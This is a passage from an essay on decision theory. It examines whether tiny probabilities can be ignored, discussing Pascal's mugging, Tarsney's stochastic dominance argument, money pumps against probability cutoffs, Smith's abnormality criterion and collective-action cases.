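The total, 1.001 × 10^-6, is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Someone using Borel's human cutoff of one in a million would ignore the outcome if they relied on the report's estimate, but not if they used the total, which is just above the cutoff.

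A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. They also mention a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or transcription mistakes, so the 11% figure is weaker evidence of how often a paper's main conclusion is wrong.

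Physicists faced this problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the probability that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The argument had around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give about a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

The safety argument did have a flaw. When the collider had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the Earth's survival is only weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be here to observe it if it had been destroyed. But their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than 10^-12 a year. So even when a safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster may still be very small.

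The correction can be enormous when the original estimate is extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong, and a 1 in a billion chance of disaster if it is. The total probability of disaster is then about 10^-13, which is above Monton's cutoff, although 10^-40 is far below it.

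Nobody has good evidence for that one in a billion, and a different guess would change the result in proportion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest part to estimate. They suggest reducing the chance of a flaw by finding several independent arguments for safety. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. Arguments that rely on the same physics are less independent, so adding them helps less.

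The possibility of error does not make every imaginable disaster this probable, either. Yudkowsky notes that if an agent raised the probability of arbitrary claims just because she is fallible, her probabilities would add up to more than one. At most a million mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of one in a million. If Pascal is wrong about physics, he could be wrong in countless ways, and very few of them involve this particular stranger having magic powers and intending to keep his promise.

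The same consideration decided Laplace's example. An agent can infer little about a particular outcome from a general chance of error without some idea of how probable that outcome is if the error occurs. Physicists had described specific ways a collider might cause a disaster. Ord and colleagues see no such mechanism for dropping a pencil, so dropping it seems no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it.

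Their argument also applies to itself, but it would raise the estimate even if it were probably wrong. If there were a 90% chance that the report's 10^-9 was right and a 10% chance that their 10^-6 was, the weighted average would be about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### Choosing a value when the evidence gives only a range

Suppose an agent's evidence shows only that an event's probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Rethink Priorities suggests that she may choose, on practical grounds, which value in that range to act on, an idea it takes from the philosopher Sarah Moss. She may therefore choose zero. But Rethink Priorities also notes that an agent can nearly always imagine a theory on which the event is impossible. If that were enough to put zero in the range, she would nearly always be allowed to ignore the event.

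The practical grounds can also favour a higher value. Rethink Priorities concedes that rounding down seems reckless if a missile has a chance somewhere in this range of stopping an asteroid that would kill everyone. Overestimating the chance would waste the price of a missile, while underestimating it could let everyone die. The agent should therefore lean towards the higher end of the range, so the stakes help determine which probability she uses.

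Rounding down is more attractive when some remote possibilities favour an act and others count against it. For example, terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer another asteroid towards the Earth. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about a deity who would reward him for raising his arms. He can just as easily imagine one who would punish him for it, so he lets the two possibilities roughly cancel without setting either probability to zero.

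Yudkowsky doubts that such possibilities cancel exactly. The mugger said he would save people, not kill them, which is at least slight evidence that he would. With enough lives at stake, even a slight difference in probability decides the matter. Schwitzgebel has two further defences: extra years of happiness may become less valuable as they accumulate, and he would rather avoid an almost certain loss than pursue a remote gain. He suggests that at some probability, perhaps 10^-50, no finite prize would justify such a loss. This cutoff comes from his attitude to losses, so it would apply even if he knew the probability exactly.

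Limited reliability therefore restricts how precisely an agent can state a probability, but does not by itself allow her to treat it as zero. If she knows only that the probability is below 1 in 900 million, she can ignore a prize worth a thousand times what it costs, because it would not be worth buying even at the highest probability in that range. But she cannot use this argument to dismiss the mugger's promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which would be worth more than her wallet at almost every probability in the range.

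## A cutoff derived from uncertainty about the rest of the world

Even an agent who can state every probability exactly may have no idea how much good and bad the world contains apart from anything she does. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the philosopher Christian Tarsney derives a probability threshold from this uncertainty. She is permitted to turn down a gamble if her chance of winning is below the threshold, however large the prize, but is often required to take it if her chance is above the threshold.

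### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance. In Tarsney's example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, another pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
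|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

The tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

Almost all decision theorists agree that a rational person never picks a dominated option, because for any result she might want from it, another option is at least as likely to turn out that well. Tarsney makes the much bolder claim that this is the only requirement, so a person may choose any undominated option.

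By itself, this rule is far too lax. It lets someone prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option gives a slightly better chance of saving anyone. Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes much stricter once the agent considers the rest of the world.

### How the background makes a gamble dominate

Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the world, measured in lives. This total is the result of her choice plus a background value that her choice does not affect. She can do nothing, or she can take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. If she considers only these results, neither option dominates, because the gamble could turn out better or worse than doing nothing.

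Now suppose she is 95% confident that the background value lies between −500 and 500 lives. Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. The chances that the total reaches three sample levels are then:

| Total value of at least | Do nothing | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 72.54% | 72.62% |
| 0 | 50.00% | 50.15% |
| 100 | 27.46% | 27.55% |

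The gamble is better at every other level too, so it dominates. To see why, take any level x and call the background value B. Saving two lives lifts the total to x if B was less than two lives short of it. Causing a death drops the total below x if B was less than one life above it. Since the two results are equally likely, the gamble improves the chance of reaching x if

P(x − 2 ≤ B < x) > P(x ≤ B < x + 1)

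The first interval is twice as wide as the second, so it contains more probability unless the density rises very steeply. It will contain more if the density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. In this example, the density changes by less than 2% over that distance.

Tarsney proves a general version of this condition. A gamble dominates doing nothing if

expected gain / expected loss > r

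where r is the largest factor by which the background density changes over a distance equal to the gap between the best and worst results. As the agent becomes more uncertain, the distribution flattens and r approaches 1, so a gamble with positive expected value eventually dominates. If the middle half of a Laplace distribution is ten times as wide as that gap, Tarsney calculates that r is about 1.15. The gamble then dominates whenever its expected gain is more than 15% larger than its expected loss.

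### What the tails must be like

The result depends on the background distribution having what Tarsney calls large tails, meaning that its density falls off no faster than exponentially. The tails of a normal distribution fall off faster than that. With a normal distribution and the same 95% range, the gamble would not dominate, because it would slightly reduce the chance of reaching any level below about −31,000 lives. However, the chance of a background value that low would be less than 1 in 10^3,000.

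Tarsney thinks people's real uncertainty does have large tails. One reason is that nobody knows how big the universe is. Under one prior that cosmologists have proposed for a finite universe, the probability that the universe is at least a given size falls only a hundredfold each time that size grows a thousandfold. A simpler reason is that an agent who gives any credence to a large-tailed distribution has large tails overall, because the large-tailed distribution outweighs the others far enough from the centre. This is a good reply, but it shows that a rule intended to limit the influence of tiny probabilities itself depends on them.

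### Where the permission begins

Suppose the agent's gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, still with a 50% chance of causing one death. With the original 95% range, the gamble has positive expected value if the chance of success is above 0.00025, but it dominates only if that chance is above about 0.0030, twelve times higher. Between these thresholds, she may take the gamble or refuse it. When success saves only two lives, the thresholds are almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.25226.

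Tarsney then considers a choice between saving s lives for sure and a probability p of an astronomical gain, with nothing otherwise. The long shot can raise the chance of reaching any level by at most p. But by giving up the sure gain, the agent misses a level that she would have reached if the background value was less than s short of it. The long shot can therefore dominate only if, for every level x,

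p > (1 − p) × P(x − s ≤ B < x)

The size of the astronomical gain does not appear in this condition, so no prize can make up for a probability that is too small. For most plausible distributions, the threshold is roughly

s / IQR

where IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Tarsney estimates this range at 10^9 lives or more, "and perhaps very much larger". Perhaps 10^21 vertebrates have lived on Earth, and nobody knows whether their lives have been good or bad on average. People know even less about life on other planets.

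The table gives the approximate threshold for several sure gains and interquartile ranges:

| Sure gain | IQR of 10^9 lives | IQR of 10^11 lives | IQR of 10^15 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life | 10^-9 | 10^-11 | 10^-15 |
| 10 lives | 10^-8 | 10^-10 | 10^-14 |
| 100 lives | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | 10^-13 |
| 1 million lives | 10^-3 | 10^-5 | 10^-9 |

The figure of 1 in a billion is therefore an upper estimate for someone who could save one life for sure. A larger sure gain raises the threshold, and greater uncertainty about the background lowers it.

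In one of Tarsney's examples, someone can either save 100 lives or reduce the risk of human extinction by 10^-9, where survival might make 10^52 future lives possible. If the interquartile range of her uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world is well above 10^11 lives, reducing the risk probably dominates saving the 100 people. If she could reduce the risk by only 10^-30, the range would have to be about 10^32 lives. If it is smaller, she is permitted to save the 100 people, even though the expected value of reducing the risk is 10^22 lives.

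### Pascal's position

Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him, or about 1/30,000 of a life. If he cares about everyone and his interquartile range is 10^9 lives, his threshold is about 3 × 10^-14. He gives the mugger's promise a probability of 10^-16, which is below that threshold, so he may keep his wallet. Promising more doesn't help the mugger unless it somehow makes Pascal more inclined to believe him.

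But if Pascal's interquartile range is above about 500 billion lives, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days dominates and he has to pay. Tarsney's own population figures make a range that large easy to believe. Tarsney accepts that his rule may require some gambles that seem absurd, but he argues that the case against choosing a dominated option is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles. If the rule does require them, then people have discovered an unexpectedly good argument for taking them. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasizes that the rule can require such gambles, since many people use the intuition against long shots to justify avoiding speculative research.

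If Pascal cared only about his own future, he could ignore much larger probabilities. Suppose the middle half of his distribution for the number of happy days he has left is 20 years wide. He could then refuse the mugger at any credence below about 1 in 15,000. So the more of the world Pascal cares about, the smaller the probabilities he may have to act on, and the less the cutoff protects him from muggers.

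Background uncertainty also sets a minimum value for the St. Petersburg game. If the prizes are 2^k lives and the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of 10^9 lives, playing dominates any sure gain below about 30 lives. The rule permits the agent to give up a larger sure gain to play, but never requires it.

### Why distant lives should affect the choice

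It seems odd that what an agent ought to do should depend on her uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom she can never affect. Tarsney answers with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for sure, or a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of none, and either choice seems reasonable.

Methuselah might choose the sure option to guarantee himself at least 100 happy years. He loses that guarantee if a box will later give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a very wide distribution centred on zero. With the distribution Tarsney specifies, the sure option gives him a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years overall, and the gamble gives him about 50.16%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so he has no good reason left to refuse it. Tarsney argues that someone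 who cares about everyone's welfare equally is in the same position, with the rest of the universe in place of the box.

The comparison does not work for someone who cares only about the difference she makes. If she wants to have saved a life herself, the number of happy beings elsewhere is irrelevant to her, so she lacks the background uncertainty that Tarsney needs. A gamble that could fail then never dominates a sure gain, even if its chance of success is 99%. The rule lets her refuse the mugger, but it also lets her refuse gambles that almost everyone would consider obligatory.

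In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) replies that people should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference they make. For example, a voter has only a tiny chance of deciding an election, but her candidate already has a substantial chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. This is a reasonable view of voting, but it will not persuade someone who gives to charity because she wants to help a particular person.

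### A permission without a recommendation

Below Tarsney's threshold, an agent may either take or refuse the long shot, but she never has to set its probability to zero, so the threshold is not a cutoff in the sense of Nicolausian discounting. She must still accept a free ticket with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of a prize, because it dominates having no ticket. She also cannot escape a requirement by dividing an outcome into many improbable parts, because dominance depends on the total chance of reaching each level of value. Tarsney stresses that the result gives no general probability below which people may ignore outcomes.

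The boundary is also imprecise. The formula s / IQR is accurate only to within a factor of about two for typical distributions, and people's estimates of their own interquartile range could easily differ by a factor of a billion. If the universe is infinite, the total value may not be finite. Tarsney admits that extending the argument to that case depends on a still unsettled theory of infinite value.

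Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with stochastic dominance, but would use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. The gamble for 2,000 lives supports his objection. At a 1 in 500 chance of success, it saves four lives on average and sacrifices half a life, yet Tarsney's rule allows the agent to refuse it under the narrow background distribution. The rule would require the agent to accept under a much wider distribution, but the right choice should hardly depend on how uncertain the agent is about other galaxies.

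Sempere's more modest proposal would not help Pascal, because the mugger's offer has a well-defined expected value. Only someone who thinks dominance is the sole requirement of rational choice may refuse on these grounds. Tarsney still favours a permissive view in his later work, partly because he thinks a strict duty to refuse such gambles conflicts with very plausible principles. On the view he prefers, an agent may have incomplete preferences, so that she prefers neither the sure gain nor the long shot, but doesn't regard them as equally good either.

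## The case that no cutoff can be justified

A cutoff sets every probability below it to zero, whereas Tarsney's rule lets an agent refuse some long shots without setting any probability to zero. Critics of cutoffs argue that they are a mistake whatever the number. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that there is no probability below which a rational person may treat risks as a separate category.

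### Two nearly equal probabilities

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that any particular cutoff is arbitrary. Selten later made a similar point about 10^-5 and 10^-10. The philosopher Martin Peterson, whom Lundgren and Stefánsson quote, asks why a lifetime risk of one in a million should be negligible if a risk only 0.001% larger is not.

Kosonen shows how this affects an agent's choices. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 is the lowest probability an agent counts, and that she values every dollar equally. A 1 in 10,001 chance of $100 million is worth nothing to her, while a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth $10,000. She will therefore pay almost $10,000 to raise her chance by about 1 in 100 million, which adds only about $1 to the expected payoff.

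Peterson thinks the limit is vague. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men clearly are. Similarly, he thinks a lifetime risk of 10^-12 is clearly negligible even if people cannot agree about 10^-6. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk is negligible must also depend on how many people face it. In a world of 10^20 people, a risk of 10^-12 to each would kill about 100 million, whereas in an isolated community of 100, even a risk of 1 in 10,000 to each would probably kill nobody.

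Pointing out that many sound rules have vague boundaries is a good reply to anyone who demands an exact number, but it does not help someone choose between Buffon's cutoff and Dembski's.

Another way to avoid an arbitrary number is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever establish whether it had done harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, so each kills about five more people in a group of 1,000:

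| Substance | Deaths without it | Deaths with it | What investigators can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | Who died of it |
| B | 10 | 15 | That it killed about five, but not which five |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing, because chance variation hides the effect |

Substance C is as deadly as substance A. Its victims are harder to detect only because more of the people exposed to it die of other causes.

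### A free ticket worth nothing

An agent who sees no value in a free lottery ticket because its chance of winning is below her cutoff violates statewise dominance. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one.

Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst who has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks alone. Two paints are alike except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit the playground is below the analyst's cutoff, he ranks the paints equally, even though one is riskier. The same problem arises for every cutoff above zero, because the chance of such a visit could be below it.

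A defender of a cutoff can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that an analyst chooses the safer of two otherwise equal paints. But if the safer paint costs a penny more and the analyst counts the price, there is no tie, and he chooses the other paint.

Kosonen shows that tie-breaking also makes preferences unstable. Suppose an agent with Buffon's cutoff can choose one of two tickets. Each gives an even chance of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of a jackpot, which is $1 billion on the first ticket and $1 million on the second. She chooses the first because of the tie-breaker. If that ticket's chance of the $100 then falls by one in a trillion, she switches to the second, giving up $999 in expected jackpot winnings to avoid an expected loss of a hundred-millionth of a cent.

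I think a defender of cutoffs can accept this result. The rule is meant to stop improbable jackpots from outweighing anything else. With a tie-breaker, it still does that, and it also favors the safer paint when that paint costs no more.

### Paying to get back what one gave away

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although they leave her worse off than if she had refused them all. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. The one that troubles Kosonen most exploits violations of Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, someone who prefers one prospect to another should also prefer a 50% chance of the first to a 50% chance of the second.

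A cutoff violates Independence because a coin toss can push a probability below it. An agent with Buffon's cutoff who values every dollar equally values a 1 in 8,000 chance of $8 million at $1,000, so she prefers it to a sure $100. If she will receive either one only when a coin lands heads, her chance of the $8 million falls to 1 in 16,000, so she ignores it and prefers the chance of $100.

If she does not think ahead, a dealer can exploit this. She begins with a ticket that gives her the long shot if a coin lands heads. She pays the dealer $10 to swap it for a ticket that gives her $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she pays him another $10 to swap the $100 for the long shot. She has then paid $20 for what her original ticket would have given her. If the coin lands tails, she has lost $10.

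An agent who predicts her own later choices will avoid this trap, but Kosonen's main version catches her too:

1. She starts with a ticket for $100 on heads. She knows that if the coin lands heads, the dealer will offer her the long shot in place of the $100.
2. She predicts that she would accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a 1 in 16,000 chance of $8 million, which is worth nothing to her before the toss.
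3. For $10, the dealer offers her a ticket that also pays $100 on heads but comes without the later offer. It is worth $40 to her after the fee, so she buys it.

She could have had $100 on heads for free by refusing both offers.

The argument assumes that the agent applies her cutoff afresh after the toss, foresees what she will then prefer, cannot commit in advance to refusing, and will pay something for a prospect she prefers.

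One reply is to drop the assumption about commitment. A resolute agent decides at the start to keep the $100 and sticks to that plan, even though she would prefer the long shot once the coin has landed heads. Kosonen argues that resolution leads to untenable results in other cases. Suppose that if a coin lands heads twelve times in a row, the agent can take a gamble with a 40% chance of death and a 60% chance of winning a dollar. Before the first toss, a plan to gamble gives her a 1 in 10,240 chance of dying, which she ignores, and about a 1 in 6,800 chance of winning the dollar, which she counts. She therefore plans to gamble, and if the coin does land heads twelve times, she must accept a 40% chance of death for a 60% chance of a dollar.

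Kosonen (2024) concludes in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that the Independence money pump undermines the case for discounting small probabilities, and adds that much of the discussion applies to other theories that violate Independence. Defenders of cutoffs therefore face no worse a problem here than some decision theorists who allow unusual attitudes to risk. This helps their case only a little, because cutoffs were supposed to stop people from giving away their money.

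### Small risks that add up to a sure death

If the limit depends on how many people face a risk, someone has to decide which people to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that both ways of doing this fail. Suppose a rule lets officials ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it affects no more than 10,000 people. A thousand towns of 10,000 people each apply the rule to the same chemical and ignore the risk. Together they have exposed ten million people, of whom about ten will die.

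Considering everyone at once instead would require officials to predict how the chemical will affect future generations and which other chemicals will come into use. Nobody has that information. A rule that requires it also cannot save officials time, and saving time was the best defence Adler could find for ignoring small risks. If officials may choose either approach, the same rule implies both that they should ignore the risk and that they should consider it.

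Lundgren and Stefánsson apply the same argument to thresholds for expected harm. If an agency ignores every chemical that causes 0.01 deaths on average, it will miss about ten deaths from a thousand such chemicals.

This is a strong objection to a cutoff that officials apply to each risk in isolation. I think the other half of the dilemma is weaker, because people with limited information can still roughly estimate the total. Aircraft designers, for example, assume an aircraft has about 100 dangerous failure conditions and divide the permitted risk among them. Their estimate may be wrong, but it is far better than treating each failure as if it were the only one.

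The problem of what to group together can arise in a single decision. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith imagines wanting to drill into a wall in an area where one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls. Half of the affected houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and both are equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he must consider the risk if he treats asbestos as a single risk, but may ignore it if he treats each colour as a separate risk.

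Describing the outcomes in more detail does not solve this problem. If he distinguishes every possible mixture of plaster, wood and concrete dust, the probability of each outcome of drilling falls below the cutoff. He would have to ignore all of them, leaving no outcomes to calculate an expected utility from.

A defender therefore needs a procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. With any such procedure, the defender must accept either fanaticism or circular preferences, the dilemma Cibinel describes in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*.

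### Rejecting fanaticism and accepting it

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove a more general result, which the devil's series of trades illustrates. Every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better than the first payoff for sure.
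- **Timidity:** for any percentage, however small, there is some probability of some finite payoff that is no worse than a chance lower by that percentage of any other finite payoff, however large.
- **Non-transitivity:** some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

A cutoff makes a theory timid, because a slightly lower chance of a prize can fall below the cutoff, and then no increase in the prize makes up for it. Theories with bounded utility are timid too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories require extreme aversion to risk, can make the best choice depend on remote events that nobody can affect, and still recommend some long shots.

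Reckless theories also have severe problems. They conflict with very plausible dominance principles, and they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite payoff. An objection to cutoffs therefore does not by itself show that people should maximize expected utility without limit.

Tarsney adds an argument against rejecting fanaticism completely. Most real long shots, like voting, slightly change a probability that was already substantial. Anyone who rejects fanaticism completely should therefore prefer some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

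To keep the example short, suppose that a shift of 1 in 3 is small enough, and that the sure improvement is one more year of life. There are three equally likely states. Each trade adds a year in every state and then takes away four years in one of them:

| Option | Years in state 1 | Years in state 2 | Years in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
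| After the second trade | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent accepts every trade and ends with three years for certain instead of four. If she also prefers four certain years to three, as she surely should, her preferences are circular. If she accepts only shifts of 1 in 10,000 or less, the same argument requires 10,000 states and 10,000 trades, which lower her certain lifespan from 10,001 years to 10,000.

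Tarsney's proof assumes only that there is no best possible outcome, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that rational preferences are not circular. The last assumption is the easiest to deny, but he considers denying it a very serious drawback.

Some cutoff rules avoid this circularity, but only because they rule out less fanaticism than they seem to. Tail discounting, for example, ignores the best and worst results of each option up to a fixed total probability, so dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change what it ignores. But because it ignores only those extremes, someone who follows it values a minute reduction in a 50% risk of human extinction just as highly as someone who maximizes expected value does.

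An agent with the incomplete preferences that Tarsney favours can avoid the circle. She may accept the first two trades in the table, treating each new option as at least as good as the one before. She must then refuse the third, because it would leave her with less than she had at the start.

### How far a smaller number helps

The objections from arbitrariness and dominance apply to every cutoff above zero. So does the money pump, which requires only a prize whose probability is between the cutoff and twice the cutoff. But some of these problems are much less likely to arise in practice if the cutoff is very small.

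With Buffon's cutoff, the dealer can set his trap with odds of 1 in 8,000 and any prize above $800,000. With Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, he could use odds of 1 in 1.5 quadrillion, but the prize would have to exceed $150 quadrillion, about 1,500 years of the world's economic output, and few people would believe he could pay it.

Tarsney's circle also gets longer as the cutoff gets smaller. If an agent ignores only shifts in probability below 10^-15, the circle has at least 10^15 steps. At one trade a second, she would need about 32 million years to complete 10^15 trades.

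The danger of overlooking a sure death depends even more directly on the cutoff chosen. If 10,000 people each run a separate risk of death just below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, we should expect about one death. No real population is large enough to produce that result with Dembski's cutoff of 10^-150. But a cutoff that low would not let Pascal ignore the mugger's promise, so he would still hand over his wallet.

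### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith agrees that a probability cutoff fails, but still thinks people may ignore some risks. He compares two ways of getting painkillers for a friend's headache: driving to the pharmacy, which carries a small risk of killing someone, and entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one marked ticket means death. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is. A probability cutoff that let someone ignore the risk of driving would therefore let them ignore the risk of the lottery too, and they would have to choose the lottery if it made the painkillers slightly cheaper.

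Smith argues that the drive is acceptable because a fatal crash would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation, such as brake failure or a pedestrian running into the road. The lottery is unacceptable because drawing the marked ticket would need no such explanation, since one ticket had to come up and each was as normal as any other. He therefore proposes that people may ignore outcomes whose abnormality, given their evidence, exceeds some threshold. They then weight the remaining outcomes by probability as usual.

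The proposal also handles the asbestos case better. Finding either blue or brown asbestos is as abnormal as finding whichever colour is less abnormal, so he cannot dismiss the whole risk by splitting it in two. Pascal can also dismiss the mugger, since a stranger with magic powers would take a lot of explaining. However, the proposal does not solve the St. Petersburg game. No sequence of tosses of a fair coin needs a special explanation, so the player ignores none of them and the expected payoff is still infinite.

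Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to the proposal, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The first is that the proposal violates statewise dominance, as a probability cutoff does. Smith replies that someone who may ignore an outcome may also treat two options as equal when they differ only in that outcome. For anyone who disagrees, he suggests using expected utility to break ties.

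Another objection is that diseases such as diabetes are abnormal but cheap to treat, so people should not ignore them. Smith answers that symptoms make a disease less abnormal, because without the disease the symptoms would need some other explanation. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a holiday.

Their third objection is that the most extreme dangers may also be the most abnormal, as with very high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. Smith replies that a high level is not abnormal just because average levels are low, though it would be if the materials had tested clean. He accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extremely severe outcomes, and thinks this is right. For example, someone choosing between two grocery shops may ignore the chance that, on one route, he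 will crash into a diplomat's car and indirectly start a nuclear war.

Smith leaves another problem open. Twenty supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so the failure of any one would be abnormal. On his theory, the failure of at least one support is no less abnormal than the least abnormal individual failure, so a prospective resident might be allowed to ignore the possibility of a collapse. But if each support has an independent 3% chance of failing, the roof has about a 46% chance of collapsing.

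## What the probability is counted over, and whether the stakes matter

A cutoff could apply to each support of Smith's roof or to the roof as a whole. Much of the gap between the proposed numbers comes from this choice of unit and from disagreement about whether the stakes should affect the cutoff. Buffon used the same cutoff for lottery tickets and for his own death, whereas aircraft engineers set a lower cutoff when more people could die.

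### From one journey to a lifetime

About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, which gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives a figure of one in a million per 500 miles, which does not fit this lifetime risk because a driver would have to cover five million miles to reach 1 in 100. The table therefore spreads the lifetime risk evenly over two journeys a day for 80 years.

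| Unit | Probability of a death | Cutoffs under which it counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| One journey | 1 in 5.8 million | All those from Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/32 to Borel's one in a million |
| One year | 1 in 8,000 | Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/32 and d'Alembert's 1/128 |
| One lifetime | 1 in 100 | Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1/32 |
| All Americans, one day | Almost certain | None |

Counting the probability over a year instead of a single journey raises it by a factor of about 700. Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs differ by a factor of only 14, so a driver's choice of unit can matter much more than her choice between the two cutoffs.

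Expected utility theory avoids this problem. Suppose a seat belt halves the risk of death and a life is worth $6 million, the value in Adler's example. Fastening the belt is then worth about 50 cents per journey and takes two seconds of effort. Over a lifetime, it is worth about $30,000 and takes 58,400 times the effort. The benefit and the effort grow by the same factor, so the driver makes the same decision whether she considers one journey or a lifetime of them.

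A defender of cutoffs can reply that the driver should choose a policy, such as always wearing a belt, and apply the cutoff to the total risk. But suppose she drives to the corner shop once a week, at a tenth of the usual risk per journey. Over 80 years these trips carry a risk of about 1 in 14,000, which is small enough to ignore under Buffon's cutoff. She could therefore adopt a policy of wearing a belt except on these trips, then add an exception for the pharmacy, and so on until she never wore one. To rule this out, the defender needs a reason, separate from the cutoff, to group all her journeys together.

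### One operator or all of them

This difficulty is worse when different people make the choices. In Kosonen's asteroid case, there are 100,000 defence systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If all of them fired, they would almost certainly save the Earth, but an operator who follows Buffon's cutoff would ignore so small a chance and not fire. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, in which if each person does better by a theory's standards, all of them together do worse by those standards.

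Kosonen considers two ways to avoid the dilemma. Operators could lower their cutoffs enough to avoid it for this asteroid, but someone can always describe a case with more, weaker systems, and only a cutoff of zero would be low enough for every case. Alternatively, operators could consider everyone's choices together and ignore an outcome only if its total probability is below the cutoff.

A reader of *Summary*, a post that condenses Kosonen's argument, asks why an operator should care about this total when she can choose only whether to fire her own system. The arithmetic supports this objection. If the other 99,999 operators all fire, there is about a 1 in 150 chance that they all miss, so her own shot has only about a 1 in 3 million chance of making the difference. Her shot matters less the surer she is that the others will fire. It still saves about 2,700 lives on average, which is an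 excellent reason to fire if doing so has only a small downside. She needs the group's probability to justify firing only because her own falls below her cutoff and she therefore ignores it.

Kosonen mentions several possible reasons for counting the group. Perhaps a group can have a duty that gives each member a duty to do her part, or perhaps people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Another reason comes from evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If the operators have similar training and reason alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that the others will fire too. Kosonen notes that this reason does not help when her decision is only weak evidence about theirs.

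Anyone who accepts one of these reasons must still decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen imagines many planets, each threatened by its own asteroid and defended by a single system that will probably miss. If the inhabitants of each planet ignore the others, nobody fires and every planet is lost. If they count one another, whether people on Earth should fire depends on how many people in distant galaxies face the same decision, which nobody on Earth knows.

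A larger group has a higher chance of at least one success only if its members' attempts can succeed or fail separately. Pascal's mugger either has magic powers or does not, so however many people hear the same promise from him, the chance that somebody gets the reward is no larger than it is for one person.

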